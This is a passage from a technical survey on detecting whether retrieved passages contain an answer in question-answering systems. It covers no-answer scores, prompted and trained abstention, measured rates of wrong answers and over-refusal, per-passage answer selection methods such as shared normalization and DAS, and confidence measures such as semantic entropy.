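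To see how large this effect could be, suppose a reader's probabilities are accurate for the training mix, where answerable questions outnumber unanswerable ones by two to one. In an even mix, the odds of "no answer" are twice as high for the same text. In the two-outcome case, the reader should therefore answer only if s_best exceeds s_null by ln 2, or 0.69, and the invented example above barely passes. If the same reader is used in a system whose passages are insufficient for only one question in ten, the odds of "no answer" fall to 2/9 of their training value, and the best threshold becomes ln(2/9), or about −1.5. A value of t tuned on a benchmark can thus be far off in a working system, even if the reader is equally good at both.

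### Verifying the proposed answer

A verifier has a narrower task than a no-answer score, which has to account for all the spans at once. The verifier takes one proposed answer, the question and the text, and predicts whether the question is answerable. Read + Verify, another 2018 system, trained its verifier separately from its reader.

In *U-Net*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2018) argued that training the two components separately is wasteful because both rely on the same understanding of the text. Their model encodes the question and passage once, then trains three outputs on that shared encoding: a pointer to the answer, a pointer to a "no answer" position, and a verifier. It also learns to locate the plausible wrong answers that crowdworkers marked in SQuAD 2.0, which trains it explicitly on near misses. At test time, the answer pointer selects a span and the verifier accepts or rejects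 it.

U-Net scored about 72 F1, roughly six points above the best reader in the original SQuAD 2.0 tests. The two models also encode text differently, so the verifier may account for only part of the gain. BERT then reached 83.1 F1 before the end of 2018, and systems on the public leaderboard passed the human score in 2019.

### A null score on other kinds of gap

High scores on SQuAD 2.0 do not show that a null score works on every kind of insufficient passage set. Chen and colleagues provide a recent test, since their 2026 scorer includes a small extractive reader with a null score. They trained it on 90,732 question-passage pairs from Natural Questions. In most of the insufficient pairs, they had replaced the sentences containing the answer with other text of the same length on the same topic. The reader computes s_best − s_null for each passage in a set and returns the largest difference.

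The reader's pairwise accuracy was 0.994 on held-out pairs of the kind it was trained on, but it did much worse on most of the six test sets.

| Test set | How the insufficient side arises | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IIRC | Question that the linked articles fail to answer | 0.904 |
| New Wikipedia articles | Question swap | 0.855 |
| HotpotQA | Substitution | 0.644 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Question swap with written near misses | 0.635 |
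| MuSiQue | Substitution | 0.625 |
| NeoQA | Deletion | 0.508 |

The reader does no better than chance on NeoQA. Chen and colleagues think this is because the news articles still contain many phrases of the right type after the needed fact is gone. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the design is limited because the reader sees only one passage at a time. For "When was Parasite's director born?", it reads d2 without d1. Whatever the threshold, it must either accept "1969" with nothing to connect Bong to the film, or reject a passage that is useful as part of the full set.

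The high IIRC figure may also overstate the reader's ability, because the sufficient sets there usually have more passages, and a maximum over more passages tends to be larger. Chen and colleagues correct the score for set size, but when they added the same 20 passages to both the sufficient and insufficient sets, accuracy fell from 0.904 to 0.686. With each extra passage, the reader is more likely to find a convincing wrong span, which then produces the largest difference.

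### Telling a language model to abstain

A prompt can instruct a language model to reply with a fixed word when the passages lack the answer, so the model needs no special output for "no answer". Some systems include this instruction as one step in choosing among candidate answers.

Chen and colleagues tested how well 12 open models follow such an instruction. The models came from seven families and had between 135 million and 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient cases, drawn evenly from the six datasets in the table above, and told it to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They limited answers to 24 tokens.

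The last column below combines the two error rates into an AUROC. For a yes-or-no signal, this is the average of the share of sufficient cases that the reader answers and the share of insufficient cases on which it abstains. The readers can therefore be compared with the scores in earlier sections, although the AUROC pools all the questions.

| Reader | Insufficient cases answered | Sufficient cases refused | AUROC of the abstention |
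|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.3% | 16.0% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 11.3% | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 68.0% | 7.7% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.3% | 13.3% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% | 0.58 |
| Falcon3-7B | 68.0% | 16.3% | 0.58 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 82.7% | 3.0% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.7% | 12.7% | 0.53 |
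| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% | 0.50 |

Even the most cautious reader answered 40% of the cases in which the passages were insufficient. Some weak readers look good if judged only by the second column. For example, Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer insufficient cases than Qwen3-8B, but it also refused almost three times as many sufficient ones, so its abstentions are less informative about the passages. Larger models generally did better, though Qwen3-8B was no better than Qwen3-4B.

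Chen and colleagues cut each passage to 1,600 characters, which may have removed the answer from some sufficient cases and made a few of the refusals correct. They report one figure for all six datasets, so it isn't clear which kind of gap the readers missed most. With 300 cases per rate, the sampling error is up to about six percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between the best and worst readers.

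Joren and colleagues found better separation in larger models on 115 human-labeled pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 50.0% of the 52 insufficient pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 53.8%, Gemma 27B on 55.8%, GPT-4o on 61.5% and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 73.1%. On the sufficient pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 11.1% and the others on less than 5%. The same calculation gives AUROCs from 0.71 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.84 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the order of the models is uncertain because there were so few insufficient pairs.

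All five of those models date from 2024, and none of the 12 readers Chen and colleagues tested is a frontier model, so neither test gives a rate for the strongest models of late 2026. Both tests do show that a fluent answer from these readers was weak evidence that the passages contained an answer.

Relying on the reader to abstain also causes a delay, because the system has to run the reader on the whole passage set before it can detect that it should have retrieved more. The models with 7 to 32 billion parameters took a median of 150 to 855 milliseconds for their short answers. The reply is also a single decision, with no threshold to adjust unless the system has access to the probability of the abstaining reply.

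### Models may abstain less once they have passages

Joren and colleagues report that supplying passages made three models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without passages and 18.6% with them. The rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that having any context may make a model more confident.

The fall in abstention alone does not establish this, because abstention should fall when the passages contain the answer. The relevant cases are those with insufficient passages. Chen and colleagues cite stronger evidence from the same research, in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Even this comparison is imperfect if the questions with insufficient passages are harder than average.

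Joren and colleagues' results for a smaller model, Mistral 7B, suggest a different conclusion. Both with and without passages, the prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain.

| Mistral 7B | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, no passages | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| MuSiQue, with passages | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA, no passages | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
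| HotpotQA, with passages | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

On MuSiQue, abstentions fell by 18 points, but wrong answers fell too. On HotpotQA, abstentions rose slightly. Because these totals combine sufficient and insufficient sets, wrong answers could still have risen on the insufficient ones. But the totals show that passages do not always reduce abstention, and that abstentions and wrong answers can fall together.

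### Refusing questions that the passages answer

A reader that abstains too much is also a poor estimator, and a test made up only of unanswerable questions can't reveal the problem.

In *PeerQA*, Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) measured both errors on questions that peer reviewers had asked about scientific papers. The papers' authors marked the text that answers each question, or marked the question as unanswerable from the paper. The test has 383 answerable and 112 unanswerable questions. Baumgärtner and colleagues gave each model the 10, 20, 50 or 100 paragraphs that a retriever ranked highest, and told it to reply "No Answer" if the paragraphs provided no information to answer the question. They also tried the whole paper and, for the answerable questions, only the marked paragraphs.

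In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of answerable questions the model answered, and the second is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. Higher is better for both.

| Model | Marked paragraphs only | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 52 / 67 | 57 / 67 | 60 / 67 | 57 / 67 | 53 / 67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49 | 44 / 65 | 50 / 63 | 56 / 57 | 45 / 73 | 25 / 83 |
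| Llama 3 8B, extended to 32,000 tokens | 40 | 48 / 67 | 47 / 64 | 38 / 69 | 26 / 78 | 38 / 77 |
| Command-R | 72 | 82 / 29 | 84 / 29 | 82 / 31 | 81 / 29 | 75 / 40 |
| Mistral 7B | 89 | 93 / 13 | 93 / 10 | 91 / 11 | 93 / 12 | 97 / 6 |

The models differ mainly in whether they tend to answer or abstain, which Baumgärtner and colleagues describe as a bias toward one of the two outcomes. Mistral 7B and Command-R answer most questions, whether answerable or not, while Llama 3 and the GPT models abstain on many of both kinds. With 50 paragraphs, the AUROC of the abstention is 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for Mistral 7B, so Mistral's rare abstentions are almost useless for predicting whether the paper has an answer.

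Giving the reader more text had no consistent effect on how often it abstained. Llama 3 abstained more often as the number of paragraphs rose from 10 to 100, and GPT-3.5 abstained by far the most when it received the whole paper. GPT-4o changed little, and oddly, it abstained on exactly 75 of the 112 unanswerable questions in every condition.

The most surprising result is in the first column, where GPT-4o received only the paragraphs marked as containing the answer and still refused more than half of the questions. Some of those refusals were probably correct, because the marked paragraphs are not always sufficient. In a check of GPT-3.5's 80 lowest-scoring answers from marked paragraphs, 11.25% needed more context from the paper, such as the meaning of an abbreviation. In another 12.5%, the marked text did not support the authors' answer well. These percentages can't be applied to the whole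 test because they come from only the lowest-scoring answers.

The labels are even less exact when a retriever picks the paragraphs. A question counts as answerable if the paper answers it, whether or not the answer is in the ten paragraphs the model sees. The retriever's top ten contained about two-thirds of the marked paragraphs on average, so a careful model should refuse some of these questions. PeerQA therefore gives an upper limit on over-abstention in those columns.

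### Why the reported rates differ so widely

Some 2026 studies report almost perfect abstention. In *In RAG We Trust?*, the model abstained in all 147 runs with off-topic passages. On the GRAB-RAG benchmark, models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing. The studies gave their readers different inputs, which helps explain why these results differ from the 40.0–99.3% in Chen and colleagues' test.

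| Study | Text on the insufficient side | Way to abstain | Form of the reply | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In RAG We Trust?* | Three true but off-topic passages | Reply "Not enough information" | Free text, matched to a list of phrases | 0% |
| Joren and colleagues, labeled pairs | Closely related text | None stated in the main prompt | Explanation, then an answer | 27–50% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | 10–100 paragraphs of a paper that lacks the answer | Reply "No Answer" | Free text | 22–90% |
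| Chen and colleagues | Near misses and sets with a fact missing | Reply "unanswerable" | At most 24 tokens | 40.0–99.3% |

The most likely explanation is near misses, passages that discuss the question without answering it. The only study here with perfect abstention used passages unrelated to the question. A model can reject unrelated passages and still fail on near misses, as the reader trained by Abdumalikov and colleagues did. The perfect result also comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the 147 runs cover only 37 different questions. With its normal retrieved passages, the same model abstained in 12.2% of runs, partly because the retriever had missed the needed text.

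The wording of the prompt probably also matters, but it can't fully explain how often models abstain. In their main prompt, Joren and colleagues told models to use only the search results but not what to do if those fell short, and the models still abstained on at least half of the insufficient pairs. In PeerQA, all the models received the same instruction, but when given 20 paragraphs, GPT-4o answered 33% of the unanswerable questions and Mistral 7B answered 90%, a difference so large that it must come from the models.

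How often a model answers without sufficient information seems to depend partly on the test. Version 0.2 of Mistral 7B answered 68.0% of the insufficient cases in Chen and colleagues' datasets, but 87–90% of the unanswerable questions in PeerQA when given retrieved paragraphs. PeerQA's instruction may explain part of the difference, because it permits "No Answer" only if the paragraphs provide no information to answer the question, and paragraphs from the right paper nearly always provide some. The questions and the amount of text also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction's wording.

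The form of the reply affects how the model decides and how the reply is scored. A limit of 24 tokens leaves no room to work through the passages before deciding, whereas Joren and colleagues asked for an explanation first. Longer replies are harder to classify because a model can give an answer and also decline to commit to it. When *In RAG We Trust?* put false values into the passages, 57.6% of the answers that repeated such a value also said that the context was insufficient or otherwise declined. Those replies would be counted differently depending on whether the scoring was based on the presence of an answer or of a refusal.

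None of these studies varies one factor while holding the others fixed. A team can easily measure how often its own reader reports that there is no answer by giving it the same questions with off-topic passages, near misses and the needed passages, all under the prompt the team will use in practice.

### Training the reader to abstain

If an instruction is not enough, fine-tuning might teach the model when to abstain. Joren and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B on 2,000 training questions from each of MuSiQue and HotpotQA. In one version, they changed the recorded answer to "I don't know" for 400 questions chosen at random. In another, they did so for 400 questions whose passages were insufficient.

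Fine-tuning made the results worse. On MuSiQue, the original model abstained on 11.8% of the test questions. After training on the random replacements it abstained on 1.2%, and after training on the insufficient ones on 2.2%. Wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. Training with no replacements reduced abstentions to zero, so the "I don't know" examples preserved some abstentions, but far fewer than fine-tuning removed.

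This experiment was small, and the way the model was selected worked against abstention. Because training was unstable, Joren and colleagues kept the version of the model with the most correct answers, giving no credit for declining to answer. Other training mixtures or rewards may do better. For instance, Abdumalikov and colleagues' reader learned to abstain on near misses once its training data included some.

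Chen and colleagues object that many training methods, even when they succeed, teach the model to recognize what it knows rather than whether the passages contain the answer. These methods reward a model for answering when its answer is right and for abstaining when it would be wrong. A model that remembers Bong Joon-ho's birth year is therefore rewarded for answering "1969" from d1 and d3, although those passages don't contain it. GRACE, a 2026 method, is meant to correct this by adding a sufficiency term to the reward, but it then needs another source of sufficiency labels.

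Later training can also weaken a reader's trained abstention. Chen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found this effect. One found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made models refuse fewer unanswerable questions. The other, AbstentionBench, found that fine-tuning for reasoning lowered abstention across 20 datasets. A reader's abstention rate therefore has to be remeasured after every model update, even if the retriever and documents stay the same.

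## Choosing among passage-answer pairs

A system can run the reader on each retrieved passage separately instead of on the whole set at once. Five passages then yield up to five passage-answer pairs, each containing a candidate answer and the passage it came from. The system picks one pair, or rejects them all and abstains. A misleading passage can't affect how the reader processes the others, and the chosen answer comes with its source. However, the system needs scores that are comparable across passages.

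The question "When was Bong Joon-ho born?" suits this approach because passage d2 answers it on its own. Passage d1 (Bong directed *Parasite*) contains no year, and the only year in d3 is 2019, when the film won an award.

### Putting scores on one scale

An extractive reader turns its span scores into probabilities within each passage. Suppose it finds two candidate spans in d2 and two in d3, with these invented scores:

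| Passage | Span | Score | Probability within the passage | Probability across both passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d2 | "1969" | 6 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| d2 | next-best span | 5 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| d3 | "2019" | 2 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| d3 | next-best span | −2 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Within d3, "2019" gets 0.98 because the only other candidate is weak, while "1969" has a strong competing candidate in d2. Picking the highest of these probabilities therefore gives "2019".

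The raw scores happen to favor "1969", but adding 5 to both d3 scores would put "2019" ahead by 7 to 6 without changing the training loss. Clark and Gardner fixed this with shared normalization, which divides by a sum over all the paragraphs sampled for a question:

P(word a in paragraph p starts the answer) = e^(s_ap) / Σ_(j ∈ P) Σ_i e^(s_ij).

Here P is the set of paragraphs, and s_ij is the start score of word i in paragraph j. The probability of the answer's end word is computed the same way. The reader still processes each paragraph separately, and the paragraphs share only the denominator. The last column of the table applies this shared denominator to whole spans. Adding 5 to the d3 scores would now cut the probability of "1969" from 0.72 to 0.24 and raise the loss, which is the negative natural log of that probability, from 0.33 to 1.42. Training therefore pushes the scores of different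 paragraphs onto one scale.

Clark and Gardner tested shared normalization on long documents, which they made by joining all the SQuAD paragraphs from one article. Their ordinary reader got worse once it had more than two paragraphs to choose from. The reader trained with shared normalization peaked at 72.4 F1 with 15 paragraphs and did not lose accuracy as they added many more. When they supplied the correct paragraph, shared normalization lowered F1 by only about half a point.

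Their no-answer score z helped less. They suspect that it doesn't fix the scale problem, since adding the same constant to z and to every span score in a paragraph still doesn't change the loss. Subtracting z from the best span's score cancels that constant, so the difference is safer to compare across passages than the span score alone.

Shared normalization ranks the pairs but can't show whether any of them is good. If d2 is missing, "2019" gets a probability of 0.98 among the remaining pairs. Training didn't penalize the reader for this, because every group of paragraphs included at least one with an answer.

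### Choosing the passage first

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), which introduced the retriever DPR, avoids comparing spans across passages. Its reader gives each passage a selection score,

P_selected(i) = exp(w · h_i) / Σ_j exp(w · h_j),

where h_i is a vector that the reader computes from the question and passage i together, and w is a learned vector. The system takes the passage with the highest selection score and returns the best span in it. During training, the reader saw 24 passages per question, one with the answer and 23 without, so it practiced rejecting passages that a retriever had ranked highly.

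The drawback is that if the wrong passage narrowly scores highest, the answer comes from that passage, however weak its best span is. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) compares this rule with picking the span with the highest final score. Selection scores also add up to 1 across the passages, so they have the same gap as shared normalization.

### Distraction-aware Answer Selection

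Both remedies require training a reader. In *Improving Zero-shot Reader by Reducing Distractions from Irrelevant Documents*, Cho, Seo and colleagues (2023) wanted to use a general language model without further training. They found that its wrong answers often had probabilities as high as its right ones. When asked who created Victoria's Secret, for example, the model chose Traci Paige Johnson from a passage about an animator known for creating a children's television series.

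Their method, Distraction-aware Answer Selection (DAS), has three steps:

1. Give the model the question and one passage, and tell it to return "unanswerable" if it doesn't know the answer. Repeat this for every passage.
2. Drop each pair whose answer is "Unanswerable" or "Answer not in context".
3. Rank the remaining pairs by P(a | q, d) · P(q | d), the probability of the answer times the likelihood of the question given the passage.

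The question likelihood serves as a measure of relevance. The model reads the passage and, instead of answering, computes how probable it would be to generate this question from it. A passage about Bong's birth makes "When was Bong Joon-ho born?" fairly likely, whereas a passage about a film award does not. Cho and colleagues average over the tokens of the question:

log P(q | d) = (1/|q|) Σ_t log P(q_t | q_<t, d).

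The table below uses invented numbers for the three passages.

| Passage | Answer | Answer probability | Question likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | unanswerable | | | dropped |
| d2 | 1969 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.240 |
| d3 | 2019 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.092 |

Answer probability alone would pick "2019", but the product picks "1969". The question is three times as likely per token under d2 as under d3. Without averaging over tokens, an eight-token question would give a ratio of 3^8, or 6,561, and the answer probabilities would have almost no effect on the choice.

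If d2 were missing, DAS would return "2019" with a product of 0.092, since it has no minimum score. It returns no answer only when the model abstains on every passage. A threshold on the product would be hard to set, because a question with a rare name or unusual wording has a low likelihood even given the passage that answers it.

### Results and dropped answers

Cho and colleagues tested two models, FLAN-T5-XL with 3 billion parameters and OPT-IML-MAX with 1.3 billion, on four datasets. DAS raised the share of answers that exactly matched the gold answer by a relative 64% on average, with gains ranging from 3% to 231%. On Natural Questions with passages from DPR, FLAN-T5-XL without DAS fell from 22.4% to 15.9% when the number of passages rose from 20 to 100. With DAS, it scored 37.8% with 20 passages and 38.0% with 100.

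The next table shows what happened to the pairs from 100 passages, averaged over the Natural Questions development set.

| FLAN-T5-XL | Without DAS | With DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs per question | 100 | 13.16 |
| Correct | 5.50 | 2.89 |
| Not correct | 94.50 | 10.27 |
| Share correct | 5.5% | 21.9% |

The filter removed 89% of the incorrect pairs, but also 47% of the correct ones. This is a good trade-off for picking one answer, because the system needs only one correct pair to remain. It is more worrying for judging whether the passages contain an answer, because the filter may remove a question's only good passage.

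The loss seems less serious because 2.3 of the 2.6 correct pairs lost per question came from passages that the dataset does not mark as evidence. Some of those passages probably did contain the answer, but for others the model may have recalled it from training or guessed, in which case "unanswerable" was the right reply. On the marked passages, correct answers fell from 1.58 to 1.27 per question, a loss of about 20%. The model abstained on 31% of the marked passages and 88% of the others. Treating abstention as a yes-or-no signal for a single passage gives an AUROC of 0.79, although many of the 100 passages were probably easy to reject.

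A rule that calls a set of passages sufficient when any passage yields an answer becomes less reliable as the set grows, even if the system performs well on single passages. With DAS, about 10% of the unmarked passages yielded a wrong answer. If such errors were independent, a set of five passages without the answer would produce at least one wrong answer 41% of the time, and a set of 100 almost always would.

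The question likelihood can't fix this, because it measures only relevance. When asked who plays Mrs. Potato Head in *Toy Story*, FLAN-T5-XL without DAS correctly answered Estelle Harris. With DAS, it switched to a passage about the pop song "Mrs. Potato Head" that names only the voice of Mr. Potato Head. Chen and colleagues tested question likelihood alone as an answerability score, taking the highest value in each set. Its pairwise accuracy averaged 0.721 over their six datasets, ranging from 0.541 on IIRC to 0.946 on new Wikipedia articles.

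Both models Cho and colleagues used date from 2022 and are very small by current standards, so these rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The two steps also didn't help equally, since dropping the unanswerable pairs made no significant difference for OPT-IML-MAX, the worse of the two models at recognizing irrelevant passages.

### Later ways to choose

*Retriever Portfolios* (2026) uses a related design that generates one candidate answer per retriever instead of one per passage. The model labels each answer as "evidence", citing the passages it used, or as "guess" if the passages don't support an answer. A judge model then receives the question and the candidates with their explanations, and picks the most trustworthy one. It may pick a guess if no evidence-based answer is persuasive.

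The labels separate whether the passages support an answer from whether the model has one, which the single label "unanswerable" doesn't distinguish. A system could treat a set of passages as insufficient when every candidate answer is a guess. However, the judge doesn't see the passages, so it can't detect when a model wrongly labels a guess as evidence.

Another option is to count how many passages yield the same answer. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) analyzes this kind of voting for systems that read many sources separately and attach labels to a case. Suppose that each source reports a label 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, and that 20% of labels are true. If two of three sources report the label, the chance that it is true is about 0.39. With the same two votes from six sources, the chance is about 0.001.

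This calculation treats a source's omission of a label as evidence against that label, which is often wrong for retrieved passages. Passage d1 gives no birth year because it is about who directed a film, so the omission doesn't make 1969 less likely. Wu notes that the problem disappears when omissions carry no information. A plain count is then easier to defend, but repeated answers may still come from passages copied from one another.

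### From sentences to a passage set

A system that only needs to know whether an answer is present can skip generating candidate answers. Lajewska and Balog (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation*, trained a BERT classifier to estimate the probability that a sentence contains part of the answer. They combined the sentence scores into a passage score, then combined the scores of three passages into a score for the set. At each step they tried both the maximum, with a threshold of 0.5, and the mean, with a threshold of 0.25.

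Suppose one passage has ten sentences, one scoring 0.95 and nine scoring 0.05. The passage's maximum score is 0.95, but its mean is only 0.14, even though it contains the answer. If the other two passages score 0.10 each, the mean of the three maxima is 0.38, which passes the threshold of 0.25. With nine other passages instead of two, the mean would be 0.185, and the system would reject the set even though it still contains the answer. A threshold for the mean therefore works only for one set size.

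Their test questions came from TREC CAsT, a benchmark for conversational search in which answers often spread over several sentences.

| Sentences to passage | Passages to set | Accuracy on sets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Mean | 0.891 |
| Mean | Mean | 0.829 |
| Maximum | Maximum | 0.790 |
| Mean | Maximum | 0.332 |

Lajewska and Balog call the best combination a strong baseline, partly because it beat GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored 0.839 when they asked it about each passage separately and accepted a set if at least one passage passed. It did considerably worse when given all three passages at once.

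But 4,035 of the 4,539 test sets contain an answer, so a system that always predicted "answerable" would score 0.889. The best method got only about nine more sets right than this baseline, and GPT-3.5 did worse than it. The results show that the choice between maximum and mean matters a great deal, but they don't show that any of these methods detects missing answers well. The sets are also less varied than their number suggests, because they are different groups of three passages for just 38 questions, and the passages without an answer include randomly chosen non-relevant ones.

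Training on additional data from SQuAD 2.0 raised accuracy on sentences from 0.752 to 0.779 but lowered the best result on sets to 0.848. Lajewska and Balog suggest that SQuAD's short answers, each contained in one sentence, made the classifier miss answers spread over several sentences.

### Predicting the usefulness of each passage

A small model can also learn which passages help a particular reader. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, ran a reader on single passages and defined the utility of each as

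v = (a + e) / 2,

where a is 1 if the reader's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and e, between 0 and 1, measures how far the passage entails that answer. Computing v requires the gold answer, so they trained a BERT-sized model to predict it from the question and passage alone. The training penalizes the predictor when it fails to score the more useful of two passages higher by a set margin, and a second term trains it to predict a. The score for a set is the highest predicted utility among its passages.

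The definition combines two properties that come apart, as the *Parasite* passages show for "When was Bong Joon-ho born?"

| Passage | Reader's answer | a | e | Utility | Passage contains an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d2 | 1969 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| d3 | 1969, from memory | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | no |
| Passage dating the birth to 1959 | 1959 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| d3 | 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

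The passages in the middle rows have the same utility, but only one of them is sufficient. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata intend this because they want to predict whether the reader will be wrong. Their AUROC therefore measures how well they predict whether the reader answers correctly given five passages, not whether the passages are sufficient.

The results below are for Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model. The self-rating column shows how well the reader's own estimate of whether its answer is true works for choosing among passage-answer pairs.

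| Test set | Self-rating | Predicted utility | Predictor trained only on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| WebQuestions | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| SQuAD | 0.63 | 0.79 | |
| PopQA | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| RefuNQ | 0.62 | | 0.81 |

RefuNQ is the most relevant dataset here because it mixes ordinary questions with questions about invented things, which no passage can answer. The predictor did much better on it than the self-rating, without having trained on such questions. But the predictor lost 6 to 13 points on three of the other datasets when trained only on SQuAD, so a team should expect to retrain it for a new kind of question as well as for a new reader.

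Individual errors suggest that the predictor relies partly on words shared by the question and passage. One question asks which magazine with a yellow border first appeared in 1888. The passages covered *Time*, which has a red border, and a periodical called *The Yellow Book*. The predictor scored them highly, and the reader answered *The Yellow Book* instead of *National Geographic*. In another case, the predictor gave a low score to a passage that contained the answer, that *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* had eight Oscar nominations.

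### Questions that no single passage answers

All of these methods have the same problem as the extractive reader with the original question, "When was *Parasite*'s director born?", because neither d1 nor d2 answers it alone. If the reader abstains on both, no pairs remain, and the system reports that there is no answer even though the set is sufficient. If d3 is also in the set and the reader answers from it, the only remaining answer is "2019".

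Better scores for single passages wouldn't solve this. Suppose a system gives each passage one score, and compare d1 with a passage that names someone else as the film's director. Neither passage gives a birth year, so the system has no reason to score them differently. But d2 completes only d1, so a rule that uses only these scores can't tell the sufficient set from the insufficient one.

Taking the maximum also ignores differences among the lower-scoring passages. If d1 has the highest question likelihood in both sets, replacing d2 with d3 leaves the maximum unchanged, and the sets tie. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, question likelihood had a pairwise accuracy of 0.712 on HotpotQA and 0.731 on MuSiQue, somewhat better than their extractive reader. Reading the passages together makes it possible to connect them but doesn't guarantee it. The part of their scorer that reads five passages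 at once had about the same accuracy as question likelihood on HotpotQA (0.714) and a lower one on MuSiQue (0.702).

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata acknowledge that multi-hop questions may need a more complex rule than the maximum. Their tests use questions that one Wikipedia passage can often answer, so the high AUROCs don't measure how well the maximum works for multi-hop questions.

### The cost of separate reading

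In a standard language model, the attention step compares every token with the others in the input. Five passages of 200 tokens require about 5 × 200², or 200,000, comparisons if the model reads them separately, and 1,000², or a million, if it reads them together. The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, so for short passages the total saving is much less than fivefold. Wu also argues that separate reading scales better, but relies only on arithmetic and reports no timings.

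Chen and colleagues measured the difference in time with one 1.5-billion-parameter model. Computing the question likelihood for each passage separately took a median of 24.5 milliseconds per set, compared with 31.8 for a yes-or-no judgment on all the passages together. But for the slowest 5% of sets, computing the likelihoods took at least 537 milliseconds, compared with at least 424 for the joint judgment.

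Scoring pairs takes more computation when the model has to write an answer for each passage. DPR's extractive reader doesn't write answers, so it could process 100 passages in one batch in about 20 milliseconds, almost the same time as for one passage. DAS has to generate an answer for each of those 100 passages, then compute a question likelihood for each of the 13 or so remaining pairs. Reading fewer passages also reduces computation. With DPR, cutting the number from 50 to 10 lowered exact match on Natural Questions only from 41.5% to 40.8%.

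The utility predictor runs a small model five times for five passages, whereas the sampling methods that Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata compared it with generate 11 answers from the full reader. Reading each passage separately also saves work in systems that retrieve in several rounds, because they can keep the scores of the old passages and read only the new ones.

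## Why confidence in an answer does not show that the passages contain it

When a reader answers "2019" from d1 and d3, it also gives that answer a probability. A system could use this probability as its answerability score with almost no extra computation, but the probability is often high even when the passages don't contain the answer. The model may have learned the answer during training, or the passages may contain only one phrase that looks like an answer.

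### The usual measures

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token has a probability given the text before it. The sequence probability of an answer r is the product of these probabilities,

P(r | x) = Π_n P(r_n | r_<n, x),

where the input x is the question and the passages. Longer answers have smaller products, so many systems take the Nth root for an answer of N tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity is one divided by that mean, so low perplexity means high confidence.

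Predictive entropy uses several sampled answers instead of one. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, estimate it from B samples as

PE(x) = −(1/B) Σ_b ln P(r_b | x).

Semantic entropy treats different wordings of an answer as the same. It groups the samples by meaning, adds up the probabilities within each group c, and averages over the set of groups C:

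SE(x) = −(1/|C|) Σ_(c ∈ C) ln Σ_(r ∈ c) P(r | x).

Suppose a reader given d1 and d3 produces two samples, "2019" with probability 0.5 and "in 2019" with probability 0.4. The predictive entropy is 0.80 because the probability is split between two wordings. The semantic entropy is only 0.11 because both wordings mean the same year. Semantic entropy better describes how sure the model is, but the answer is still wrong.

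Some methods ignore the probabilities and compare only the texts of the samples. For example, the eigenvalue score is a continuous version of counting the different meanings among the samples, so it is close to 1 when the samples all agree.

Other measures come from questioning the model directly. P(True) comes from showing the model its answer and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the reply. P(IK), for "I know", comes from asking the model, before it tries to answer a question, whether it can. Stated confidence is a number the model writes alongside its answer, such as 90 out of 100.

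### How insufficient passages lead to confident answers

Most of these measures are conditional on the model answering. Suppose that a reader given d1 and d3 would decline 70% of the time if the prompt allowed it, answer "2019" 27% of the time and answer "1969" 3% of the time. If the prompt requires an answer and the two years keep their proportions, the probability of "2019" rises to 0.27/0.30, or 0.90. This is the probability of "2019" given that the reader answers, so it doesn't reflect the 70% chance of declining.

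Cho and colleagues point out that greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, tends to produce high-probability text whether or not the answer is right. Averaging over tokens can make a wrong answer's confidence score even higher. In their Victoria's Secret example, the reader wrongly answered "Traci Paige Johnson". Suppose "Traci" had a probability of 0.3, but "Paige" and "Johnson" then had 0.98 each because the passage gives the full name. The whole answer would have a probability of 0.29, but the geometric mean of its token probabilities would be 0.66.

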